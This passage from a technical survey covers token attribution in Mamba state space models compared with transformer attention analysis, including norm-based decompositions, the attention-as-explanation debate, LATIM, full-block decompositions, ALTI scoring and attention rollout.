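where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions. The exponential and the division are what allow each row to be read as shares. There is one matrix per head. BERT-base, an early transformer for text, has 12 layers of 12 heads and therefore 144 matrices, few enough to plot and look through.

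Reading these plots as attributions assumes that a token with a larger weight contributes more. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that this can fail because the weight is only one of two factors. They rewrote the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ maps it back to the model's usual width. Token $j$'s contribution is the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and they measured its size by its length. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, the token contributes almost nothing, whatever its weight.

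Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each passage, receives very large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors these weights multiply are short where the weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two factors largely cancel. They also tested a German-to-English translation model, using text in which human annotators had marked the corresponding words. Picking the source word with the longest contribution vector (the weight times the transformed vector) gave an alignment error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% in the best layer for picking the word with the largest weight.

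Attention is also only part of a transformer layer. The layer adds each token's original vector back to the attention output, and BERT then normalizes the sum. For several heads, and before normalization, the contribution becomes

$$T_i(x_j) = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j) + \delta_{ij}\, x_i$$

where $h$ numbers the heads and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, used this sum to estimate how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. Judged by BERT-base's attention weights alone, the answer was 97%. Including the value vectors lowered it to 85%, and including the original vector and the normalization lowered it to 19%.

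These transformer decompositions add up exactly only because they hold fixed some quantities that depend on the input, including the attention weights and the normalization divisor.
Freezing coefficients is therefore necessary for transformers as well as for Mamba.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known criticism of attention as an explanation came from experiments on recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied models in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then combines its states. They argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

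Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of word importance. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. When Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, they often found very different ones. In one negative review, the model's weights highlighted "waste", but moving the weight to words such as "was" gave practically the same prediction.

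Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained component computes the attention weights, so a trained model might never produce weights that are chosen freely for each text. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Their experiments showed that some of the original tasks were poor tests. On one news classification task, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model barely needed attention.

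Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. They partly succeeded, which supports part of the criticism. But the alternative weights were usually less informative. A simpler classifier that sees each word separately scored 0.700 on film reviews when guided by them, compared with 0.905 using the original weights and 0.863 using equal weights. They concluded that the answer depends on whether we want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

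Later work did not settle whether attention counts as an explanation. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention weights correlate well with other importance measures, and tested whether showing people the weights increased their trust and reliance. They concluded from this human study that attention could not serve as an explanation even for these tasks. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

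When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had already mixed the words, so the weight on one position reflected many words. This matters for Mamba because it also mixes tokens, both across layers and within each layer.

### Which assumptions fail in Mamba

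**Mamba never explicitly computes a matrix of token weights.** *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) both mention this as an obstacle to explaining Mamba models. It also makes experiments like Jain and Wallace's harder. An experimenter can overwrite a single attention weight while a transformer runs, but changing a token's step size in Mamba changes that token's weight in every later output, along with the weights of all the tokens before it.

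Mamba's weights cannot be read as shares of the output, because they can be negative and their total is not fixed. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if each weight is not divided by its row's total, a token with a longer vector gets larger weights from every position and can dominate the output. A weight of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the other weights in its row and of the inputs they multiply.

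**Mamba's weights depend on the tokens in between.** In attention, other tokens affect $\alpha_{ij}$ only through the softmax denominator, which rescales the whole row, so the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their keys and the query. In Mamba, a token between the two can change that ratio because it shrinks the earlier token's contribution to the state but not the later token's.

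Ali and colleagues show the difference with a counting task in which the layer outputs the length of the current run of ones. After 0, 1, 1 the answer is 2, and after 1, 0, 1 it is 1. In their simplified attention head, each token is a single number with no information about its position. Both sequences end in a 1 and contain the same earlier tokens, so the head must give the same output for both. Ali and colleagues prove this by solving for the head's parameters. To count correctly on 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, the head must weight all tokens equally and multiply their average by three, so it outputs 2 instead of 1 for 1, 0, 1. Real transformers add position information and stack many layers, so this is a limit on comparing tokens in pairs rather than on transformers in general.

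In the Mamba solution, replacing the zero in 1, 0, 1 with a one raises the output from 1 to 3. One unit of that increase comes from the new token and the other from the first token, which the zero had erased. The zero's contribution was 0, so the attribution did not show its role in erasing the first token.

**The convolution has already mixed neighbouring tokens.** In a transformer layer, the value vector at position $j$ is computed only from the vector at position $j$. Mamba's convolution typically spans four positions, so if token 5 is important, part of its influence appears in the table under positions 6, 7 and 8.

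**A gate follows the mixing.** Within a channel, the gate scales every token's contribution equally, so their ranking by size stays the same. But it can nearly shut off a channel with large weights while letting one with small weights through. It can also be slightly negative, which reverses the sign of every contribution in the channel.

Han and colleagues tested which of Mamba's differences from linear attention matter most for image tasks, and found that the decay of the state and the design of the block account for most of Mamba's advantage. These parts also make attention analysis difficult to transfer, because the decay makes the weight between two tokens depend on the tokens that separate them, and the block adds a convolution and a gate.

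### Hundreds of tables per layer

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 12 layers of three heads each, or 36 attention matrices in total. A single layer of Vision Mamba-Tiny has 384 tables, one per channel. With the common choice of $N = 16$, there are 6,144 tables per layer if each state coordinate is counted separately.

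The tables vary less than this count suggests, because the channels in a layer share $B$ and $C$. Ali and colleagues note that the tables differ only because of the channels' decay rates and step sizes. Han and colleagues therefore compare Mamba to attention with a single head. Hundreds of tables per layer are still too many to inspect, so researchers usually combine them.

For one of their explanation methods, Ali and colleagues average the tables over all the channels in each layer. The trouble is that positive and negative weights can cancel in the average even when the contributions don't. For example, suppose a layer has two channels and two earlier tokens:

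| | Weights in channels 1 and 2 | Average weight | Inputs | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | +1, −1 | 0 | 3, −3 | 3, 3 |
| Token 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Token 1 contributes 15 times as much as token 2 in both channels, but its average weight is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging would fix this example, but it would hide whether a token pushes a channel up or down, which affects how its contributions combine in the output projection. Both averages count every channel equally, including those that the gate has nearly shut off.

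Kobayashi and colleagues' method for several heads avoids this problem by multiplying each weight by its transformed vector and adding the resulting vectors across heads before measuring the length. Any contributions that cancel in this sum also cancel in the model's output.

### What carries over

Mamba's most important similarity to attention is that its recurrence, with frozen coefficients, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, just as an attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors. Pitorro and Treviso model their Mamba decomposition on the transformer formula for $T_i(x_j)$.

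The tables also look like attention maps. Ali and colleagues plotted Vision Mamba-Tiny's tables next to DeiT-Tiny's attention maps, and those of a 130-million-parameter Mamba next to those of Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. In both kinds of model, links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. The image models' maps also had bands linking each patch to those directly above and below it. Wolf and colleagues reported a similar resemblance for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, although its maps looked more continuous than those of RWKV.

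However, both comparisons were visual, and both papers plotted rescaled absolute values for Mamba, which lose the weights' sign and scale. Weights of −4, 0 and 2 are plotted as 1, 0 and 0.5, and so are weights of 0.004, 0 and 0.002. Ali and colleagues warn that some columns that stand out in their plots have little activity in practice. The plots are evidence that large weights fall in similar places in the two architectures, but they don't show whether the weights act in similar ways.

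Knowing where the large weights are is enough for some purposes. Attention rollout, which multiplies matrices across layers to trace influence back to the input, can run on any token-to-token matrix. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) uses the correspondence between Mamba-2's $B$ and $C$ and the keys and queries of attention to choose which video tokens to keep. A poor choice lowers accuracy, which is easy to measure, so the scores don't have to be faithful explanations.

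Wolf and colleagues used AMPLIFY, a prompting technique that improves a larger model's prompts with attributions from a smaller model. A 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba improved from 44.5% to 53.1% on Snarks, a test of recognizing sarcasm, with attributions from Ali and colleagues' table, which covers only the recurrence. It reached 56.2% with a table that also included the convolution, activation and gate.

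## Decomposing the whole Mamba block: convolution, activation, gate and normalization

Ali and colleagues' table covers only the recurrence at the core of the Mamba block. Its weights $\alpha_{ij}$ don't show how much of the value at position $j$ came from token $j$ itself, or how much of the result remains after gating.

Researchers have extended the table to the rest of the block in two ways. Wolf and colleagues treat every nonlinear factor as a constant and multiply the steps together as matrices. Pitorro and Treviso follow each token through the convolution and apply the activation function to each token's part separately. Apart from bias terms, the contributions add up to the block's output in the first method, but only approximately in the second.

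### What the core table leaves out

Let $p_m$ be token $m$'s value in one channel after the first projection. With a filter that spans four positions, a Mamba-1 block then computes

$$\psi_j = \sum_{r=0}^{3} f_r\, p_{j-r} + b, \qquad x_j = \psi_j\,\sigma(\psi_j), \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad o_i = g_i\, y_i$$

Here $f_r$ and $b$ are the filter's weights and bias, $\psi_j$ is the output of the convolution, $x_j$ is the input to the recurrence and $g_i$ is the gate. The core table covers only the third equation.

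Suppose there are two tokens with $p_1 = p_2 = 1$, and the filter adds the current and previous values. The convolution outputs are 1 and 2, and SiLU turns them into 0.731 and 1.762. Let the core weights at position 2 be 0.5 for position 1 and 1 for position 2, and let the gate be 2. The recurrence outputs $0.366 + 1.762 = 2.127$, which the gate doubles to 4.25.

According to the core table, position 1 supplied 17% of this output and position 2 supplied 83%. But half of the convolution output at position 2 came from token 1. If we divide position 2's 83% evenly between the two tokens, token 1's share rises to 59%.

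The convolution also affects the coefficients. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) describes a block with several heads in which $B$, $C$ and the input to the recurrence pass through the convolution and activation, while the step size bypasses them. With a four-position filter, the write and read factors at each position therefore depend on up to four tokens. In Mamba-1, the step size does too, because the layer computes it from the convolved values. Neither decomposition attributes this influence to individual tokens, since both treat $\alpha$ as fixed.

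### Freezing the activation, gate and normalizer

Wolf and colleagues' method relies on the form of SiLU. Because SiLU($\psi$) is $\psi$ times $\sigma(\psi)$, we can compute $\sigma(\psi)$ on the actual input, treat it as a constant, and be left with a linear function of $\psi$. The gate is already a multiplier. Every step is then a matrix, and for one channel the block becomes

$$o = Hp, \qquad H = W'\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

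| Factor | What it contains | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | The filter weights, with each row shifted by one position | No |
| $Z$ | $\sigma(\psi_j)$ for each position, on the diagonal | Yes, frozen |
| $\alpha$ | The core table from unrolling the recurrence | Yes, frozen |
| $W'$ | The gate for each position, on the diagonal | Yes, frozen |

Multiplying the matrices gives the weight of token $m$ in output $i$:

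$$H_{im} = g_i \sum_{r=0}^{3} \alpha_{i,m+r}\;\sigma(\psi_{m+r})\;f_r$$

The sum runs over the four positions where token $m$ enters the recurrence, which are its own and the next three. Terms with $m + r > i$ are zero. In the example, token 1 enters at positions 1 and 2 and has a weight of $2 \times (0.5 \times 0.731 + 1 \times 0.881) = 2.49$. Token 2 has a weight of $2 \times 0.881 = 1.76$. Both projected values are 1, so each token's contribution equals its weight, and the two contributions add up to the output of 4.25.

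In general, $H_{im}$ is still a weight, and the contribution in that channel is $H_{im}\,p_m$. Wolf and colleagues leave out the block's first and last projections because these don't mix tokens. But the projections do mix channels, so they are needed to work out how contributions in different channels combine.

The sum also omits two terms. The first comes from the convolution's bias $b$, since Wolf and colleagues ignore biases. It adds $g_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma(\psi_j)\,b$ to the output, and this term doesn't belong to any token. The second is the direct path $D$, which their formula for $\alpha$ leaves out. Adding $D$ to the diagonal of $\alpha$ restores the direct path, but the bias has to remain a separate term.

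Mamba-2 loses one of its advantages for attribution when the whole block is decomposed. The channels in a head share a core table, but each channel has its own filter, activation values and gate, so a layer has one $H$ per channel rather than one per head.

Mamba-2 also needs a factor for the normalization after the gate. Wolf and colleagues compute the divisor from the actual input and place its inverse in another diagonal matrix, $\mathbb{N}$, so that $H = \mathbb{N}W'\alpha ZM$. Their printed formula for the divisor subtracts the mean first, which gives the standard deviation, but the layer they name, GroupRMSNorm, divides by the root mean square, which doesn't subtract the mean. For a group with the two values 3 and 1, the root mean square is 2.24 and the standard deviation is 1, so the printed formula would make every contribution more than twice as large as it should be. The ranking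 of tokens within a group would stay the same, but groups with different means would be on different scales.

The same approach works for other recurrent architectures, including RetNet and HGRN, which Wolf and colleagues cover in an appendix:

| Architecture | Before the mixing | Mixing | After the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Convolution, frozen activation | Core table | Gate |
| Mamba-2 | Convolution, frozen activation | Core table | Gate, normalizer |
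| Griffin | Convolution | Core table | Gate |
| RWKV | Token shift, which they omit | Core table | Gate |
| RetNet | None | Retention matrix | Normalizer, gate |
| HGRN | Frozen activation | Core table | Gate |

Griffin has no activation function between its convolution and its recurrence, so the only nonlinear factors to freeze are the gate and the recurrence's coefficients. RWKV blends each token with the previous one before mixing. For simplicity, Wolf and colleagues leave this step out for the values, so their RWKV version is less complete.

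### Which factors matter on images

Wolf and colleagues tested how much each factor adds to the explanation by removing it from $H$ while leaving the model unchanged. They used a small Vision Mamba and the ImageNet-Segmentation dataset, in which people have outlined the main object in each photograph. They used the attribution map for the model's classification as a guess at the region inside the outline. The main score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area that the guess and the true region share, divided by the total area they cover together.

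| Factors included | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.60 | 62.51 |
| All except the activation | 79.32 | 62.41 |
| All except the gate | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| Recurrence only | 72.39 | 53.19 |
| All except the convolution | 70.01 | 50.64 |

The full table scores much higher than the recurrence alone, but the effect of each factor depends on which others are included. Adding the gate to a table that already has the convolution and activation raises the score by 6.7 points, while adding the gate and activation to the recurrence without the convolution lowers it by 2.6. The gate therefore seems to help only if the explanation also traces each position's value back to the right tokens.

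The activation barely matters here, possibly because $\sigma(\psi)$ is always between 0 and 1, so leaving it out can't change the sign of any term. The gate, by contrast, can be large, close to zero or slightly negative. The difference of 0.10 is also too small to interpret. In the same paper's main comparison, Ali and colleagues' table, which also covers only the recurrence, scores 54.24 rather than 53.19.

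Overlap with an outline is a weak test of faithfulness, since a model might recognize a boat partly from the water around it. Wolf and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the tables, and a smoother map may overlap better with a solid object whether or not it reflects what the model used. They have some evidence that doesn't depend on outlines. When they added or removed words from film reviews in order of their scores, including the gate consistently improved the results.

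### Following one token through the block

Pitorro and Treviso start from the token rather than from the matrices. Their method, LATIM, produces a contribution vector $T_i(x_m)$ for every pair of positions. It has three steps:

1. **Split the convolution.** Token $m$ enters the convolution outputs at positions $m$ to $m+3$, with a different filter weight each time. This gives four pieces, $f_0 p_m$ to $f_3 p_m$.
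2. **Pass each piece through the recurrence.** The piece at position $m+r$ gets the core weight $\alpha_{i,m+r}$, plus $D$ if that position is $i$ itself.
3. **Apply the rest of the block.** The gate multiplies the total in each channel, and the output projection combines the channels into one vector.

Written for all channels at once, with $\odot$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, this is

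$$T_i(x_m) = W_o^{\top}\left[\, g_i \odot \sum_{r=0}^{3} \left(\alpha_{i,m+r} + \delta_{i,m+r} D\right) \odot \phi\!\left(f_r \odot p_m\right) \right]$$

where $W_o$ is the output projection, $\delta$ is 1 when its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise, and $\phi$ is whatever takes the place of the activation. For Mamba-2, the frozen normalizer multiplies the bracket before the projection. Pitorro and Treviso leave any offset that the normalizer adds unassigned.

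The paper's published formula uses different indices, pairing token $m$'s pieces with positions $m+1$ to $m+4$, so the token would never enter the recurrence at its own position. This conflicts with the paper's definition of the convolution, which gives positions $m$ to $m+3$.

LATIM's vectors include the output projection, so contributions that cancel between channels also cancel in the vector. Wolf and colleagues' approach produces a separate table for each channel, and someone still has to decide how to combine them. LATIM's vectors can be used directly in scoring methods designed for transformers, such as ALTI, which measures how much closer each contribution brings the sum to the output.

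The activation $\phi$ is difficult to decompose because SiLU isn't additive. Pitorro and Treviso looked for an additive approximation, trying first- and second-order Taylor expansions around zero, which replace SiLU with $v/2$ or $v/2 + v^2/4$. Applying SiLU itself to each piece produced the smallest errors in every layer, so they adopted that approximation.

The error is the average difference between a layer's true output and the sum of its token contributions. For a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, it was 0.21 in the first 16 layers, 0.45 in the next 16 and 0.57 in the last 16. These are absolute differences, so without the typical size of the outputs at each depth, we can't tell whether the approximation gets worse in later layers or whether those layers produce larger numbers.

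### Removing the activation from the model

Pitorro and Treviso also made the decomposition exact by changing the model. Without an activation between the convolution and the recurrence, $\phi$ is the identity function, and the pieces add up exactly once the coefficients, gate and normalizer are frozen. They continued pretraining the 370-million-parameter model on about a billion tokens of web text while gradually replacing SiLU with the identity, then fine-tuned it to translate German into English.

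| Activation | COMET | Alignment error rate | Error by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 83.4 | 0.47 | 0.21, 0.45, 0.57 |
| SiLU, with continued pretraining | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.21, 0.43, 0.54 |
| ReLU | 82.8 | 0.51 | 0.35, 0.83, 1.07 |
| None | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model without an activation scored 83.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality for which higher is better, compared with 83.4 for the original. The fairer comparison is with the SiLU model that had the same extra pretraining, which scored 83.6, so removing the activation lowered the score by about 0.3 points. This suggests that the activation isn't very important for translation, although a single task doesn't show how the change affects a language model's other abilities.

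More surprisingly, eliminating the approximation error left the alignment error rate at 0.46, the same as for the SiLU model with continued pretraining. Either the approximation rarely changes which source word gets the highest score, or word alignment is too coarse a test to detect the difference.

### Two ways to split SiLU

Retraining is necessary only if each piece's value must not depend on the other pieces. In LATIM's formula, only $\phi$ meets that requirement. The core weights and the normalizer depend on several tokens, and Pitorro and Treviso freeze them. They could treat the activation the same way by replacing $\phi(f_r \odot p_m)$ with $\sigma(\psi_{m+r}) \odot f_r \odot p_m$. The contribution vector would then be $W_o^{\top}(H_{im} \odot p_m)$, which combines Wolf and colleagues' weights with LATIM's output projection. This decomposition would be exact for the original model,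 with the convolution's bias as a separate term.

The next table compares the two ways of splitting SiLU when two tokens supply the pieces:

| Pieces | SiLU of their sum | SiLU applied to each piece | Frozen $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.762 | 0.731 + 0.731 = 1.462 | 0.881 + 0.881 = 1.762 |
| 3 and −1 | 1.762 | 2.858 − 0.269 = 2.589 | 2.642 − 0.881 = 1.762 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 1.762 − 0.238 = 1.523 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

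Applying SiLU to each piece separately works worst when the pieces have opposite signs. In the last row, the two pieces cancel and nothing enters the recurrence, but their separate SiLUs add up to 1.523. In the earlier two-token block, where the pieces have the same sign, this method gives contributions of 2.19 and 1.46, which add up to about 14% less than the output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues faced the same problem in transformers, where an activation function also acts on a mixture of tokens, in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023). They rejected applying the function to each token's part separately as mathematically invalid, because the results don't add up to the output, and used integrated gradients instead. This method moves all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each input's effect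 along the way.

For a function of a sum, this method gives a simple answer. Let the pieces be $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and their total $s$. With a baseline of zero, the contribution of piece $k$ to SiLU($s$) is

$$a_k \int_0^1 \mathrm{SiLU}'(ts)\,dt = a_k\,\frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(s) - \mathrm{SiLU}(0)}{s} = a_k\,\sigma(s)$$

This is exactly the frozen-$\sigma$ split. When $s = 0$, the limit is $a_k/2$. Freezing $\sigma$ therefore divides the activation's output in proportion to the pieces, with zero as the reference input. The derivation covers only the activation, so it doesn't justify freezing the gate, the normalizer or the coefficients of the recurrence.

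### What an exact sum tells us

If the contributions don't add up to the output, the decomposition contains a mistake or omits something, such as the direct path or the correct normalizer. An exact sum also leaves no remainder that could include an important token's contribution.

The frozen decomposition doesn't show how the output would respond to a different input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended freezing to entire transformers, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Golden froze the attention weights, the normalizers and the nonlinear parts of the activations, then computed one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector, with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision.

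This worked only for the input on which Golden had computed the matrices. Even a small change to the input breaks the match, so every new sequence needs new matrices. The ordinary gradient, by contrast, predicts the effect of a small change but doesn't reconstruct the output.

SiLU(1 + 1) shows the difference. Freezing $\sigma(2)$ at 0.881 gives each piece a contribution of 0.881. With $\sigma$ frozen, raising the first piece from 1 to 1.1 would add 0.088 to the output, but it actually adds 0.109 because $\sigma$ also increases. The exact split's 0.881 also differs from LATIM's value of 0.731, which is the output the piece would produce on its own, and from the 1.031 drop in output when the piece is removed from the full sum.

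The discrepancy can be much larger for the normalizer. Suppose a group has two channels, and before normalization token 1 contributes $(3, 0)$ and token 2 contributes $(0, 1)$. Dividing by the root mean square, 2.24, reduces token 2's contribution in the second channel to 0.45. Without token 1, the divisor would be 0.71 and token 2 would contribute 1.41, about three times as much. The exact decomposition does not attribute this reduction to token 1.

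More than one split can also sum exactly to the output. The gate is computed from the current token, so we could hold the output of the recurrence constant and attribute the result through the gate instead. In the two-token block, the whole output of 4.25 would then belong to token 2, and token 1's share would fall from 59% to zero. Most people would reject this split because it gives no credit to the stored content, but that is a judgement about what an attribution should measure, since both splits are exact. MambaLRP, which passes relevance backward from the output, has its own rules about which factors to treat as constants.

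### Blocks that are easier to decompose

Mamba-3 removes some of these complications, although its designers had other reasons for the changes. Lahoti and colleagues dropped both the short convolution and the activation that follows it. Putting the convolution back in a 440-million-parameter model slightly worsened perplexity, from 15.72 to 15.85 (lower is better). Models made only of Mamba-3 and feed-forward layers also omit the normalization after the gate, because normalizing $B$ and $C$ keeps training stable. With frozen coefficients, only the core table and a gate remain, so the contributions add up exactly without approximation or retraining.

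However, developers mostly use Mamba layers in hybrid models, which include the normalizer again. Lahoti and colleagues found that a normalizer before the gate helped hybrid models retrieve information from texts longer than their training texts. On one retrieval test at twice the training length, it raised accuracy from 9.4% to 96.0%.

A model can also be designed partly for attribution. *SSM-CGM* (Isaac, Collin and Patel, 2025) uses a Mamba-2 model to predict glucose levels over the next hour in people with and without diabetes. In ordinary Mamba-2, each head multiplies its weights by different values, so a large weight in one head can matter less than a small weight in another. In SSM-CGM, all heads share the same values, the average of those they would otherwise have received, and the same readout from the state. The heads then differ only in how they write to the state and forget, which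 puts their weights on a common scale.

Sharing values across heads addresses the problem of averaging their tables, since equal weights now multiply equal values. It didn't obviously reduce accuracy. With 24 hours of past data, the average error was 5.66 mg/dL, compared with 6.06 for a Temporal Fusion Transformer of similar size. The benchmark doesn't include an otherwise identical Mamba-2 with separate values, so it can't isolate the effect of sharing them. Isaac and colleagues also report that the maps became smoother and more stable, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more faithful.

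The maps cover only the core of the block. Isaac and colleagues omit the direct path so that the current reading doesn't dominate, and they discard the signs of the weights before rescaling each row to sum to one. They also don't trace values back through the convolution, which spans eight readings taken five minutes apart, so a peak in the map could come from any reading in the 35 minutes before it. They describe the maps as associational. To examine what would happen if someone's heart rate rose, they change the input and rerun the model.

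## Turning contribution vectors into scores and following them through layers

Decomposing a block gives one contribution vector for every pair of positions, in every layer. A 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers produces about 24 million of these vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens, each with 1,024 numbers. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "Paris" needs one number per input token. Producing those scores requires turning vectors into numbers and combining the layers, and both steps can lose information.

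### From a vector to a number

The simplest score is the length of the contribution vector, its ℓ2 norm $\|T_i(x_j)\|_2$, which Kobayashi and colleagues used for transformers. The norm is never negative and ignores direction, so a token whose vector points away from the final output scores as high as one whose vector is equally long but points towards it.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a score called ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It measures how much closer a contribution brings the sum to the output, starting from zero:

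$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\right)}$$

The ℓ1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. A contribution gets a score of 0 if it is further from the output than the zero vector is, and the remaining scores add up to 1.

Ferrando and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. In the transformers they studied, the output vectors for different tokens point in similar directions but the contribution vectors vary more in direction, so measuring only their length loses useful information. A few coordinates also have very large values, which can dominate the ℓ2 norm because it squares them.

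A third score is the token's direct contribution to the logit of a word $w$, $T_i(x_j) \cdot U_w$, where $U_w$ is that word's row in the final matrix. These scores can be negative, and they add up to the whole layer's contribution to that logit.

The three scores can disagree completely. Suppose that three tokens contribute to an output of $(2, 2)$, and that two candidate words, A and B, have the rows $(-1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$:

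| Token | Contribution | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 distance to output | ALTI | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−4, 0) | 4.00 | 8 | 0% | +4 | −4 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3 | 25% | −3 | +3 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 1 | 75% | +1 | +3 |

Token 1 has the largest norm, but ALTI gives it a score of zero because its contribution vector is farther from the output vector (8) than the zero vector is (4). Token 1 is also the main reason that word A has a positive logit, so a token can oppose the output vector while supporting a particular prediction.

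Both words have a logit of 2, so neither column explains why the model would prefer one of them. To explain such a preference, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) scores the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have". Here, the three tokens contribute +8, −6 and −2 to the difference between the logits of A and B.

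ALTI also handles cancelling contributions poorly. With the same output, a contribution of $(5, 5)$ would point in the output's direction but score 0, because it overshoots by 6. In the earlier example with contributions of +1, +1 and −2, the output is zero, so ALTI would divide zero by zero.

Pitorro and Treviso applied all three scores to LATIM's contribution vectors. On a synthetic copying task with Mamba-2, the norm identified the copied tokens better than ALTI, with an average precision of 0.86 against 0.71. With Mamba-1, ALTI was slightly better, at 0.47 against 0.41. So the choice of score can matter even when the decomposition is the same.

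### Attention rollout

Scores within one layer describe how its output depends on its own input, and after the first few layers that input already mixes many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed this with attention rollout. For each layer, they average the attention matrices over heads and combine the result with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual path:

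$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the values of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's value is the product of the weights on its links. This treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along its link.

In a small transformer trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. In a larger model trained to classify film reviews, both methods correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance (0.13 and 0.09).

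Ali and colleagues adapted rollout to Mamba by averaging the implicit attention matrices over all $D$ channels:

$$A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha^{(l,d)}$$

They multiply these matrices across layers and, for an image classifier, take the row for the classification token. For models that scan the image in both directions, they first add the two directions' matrices.

In a transformer, each row of $W$ and $I$ adds up to one, so averaging the two matrices gives another set of proportions. Mamba's weights have no fixed scale. If we doubled $C$ and $D$ throughout a Mamba-1 layer and halved its output projection, the model would compute the same function, but the weights from earlier tokens would double relative to the identity. Rollout would therefore give different scores for two models that compute the same function. Positive and negative weights can also cancel, both in the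 channel average and between paths through different layers.

Rollout also leaves out most of what happens between layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists the value and output projections, normalization and feed-forward layers among the omissions, and uses rollout only to describe how attention spreads information. A Mamba rollout built on the core table also omits the convolution, activation and gate.

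In language models, rollout favours early tokens for a reason unrelated to their content. Suppose that every position divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. For the third of three tokens, rollout gives these shares:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that can influence each position. Biccari and colleagues use a classical result on such matrices to show when all rows of a rollout approach the same profile. They measured stronger convergence with depth in their trained models, where every position can influence every other. But in a causal model, only the first token can influence the first position, so the only profile that all rows can share gives 100% to the first token.

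This argument doesn't carry over exactly to Mamba, because its rows aren't proportions, but Mamba's first position also receives input only from itself. Mamba's weights may add to the bias. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model built from Mamba layers, the share of implicit attention going to the first token rises with depth and dominates the last layers. These large weights may still multiply small inputs, as with BERT's separator token, but rollout can't account for this because it doesn't use the inputs.

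### Mamba-Attribution

Rollout gives the same map whichever class or word we ask about. Ali and colleagues' second method, Mamba-Attribution, makes the map specific to one class by using gradients. For each layer, it computes

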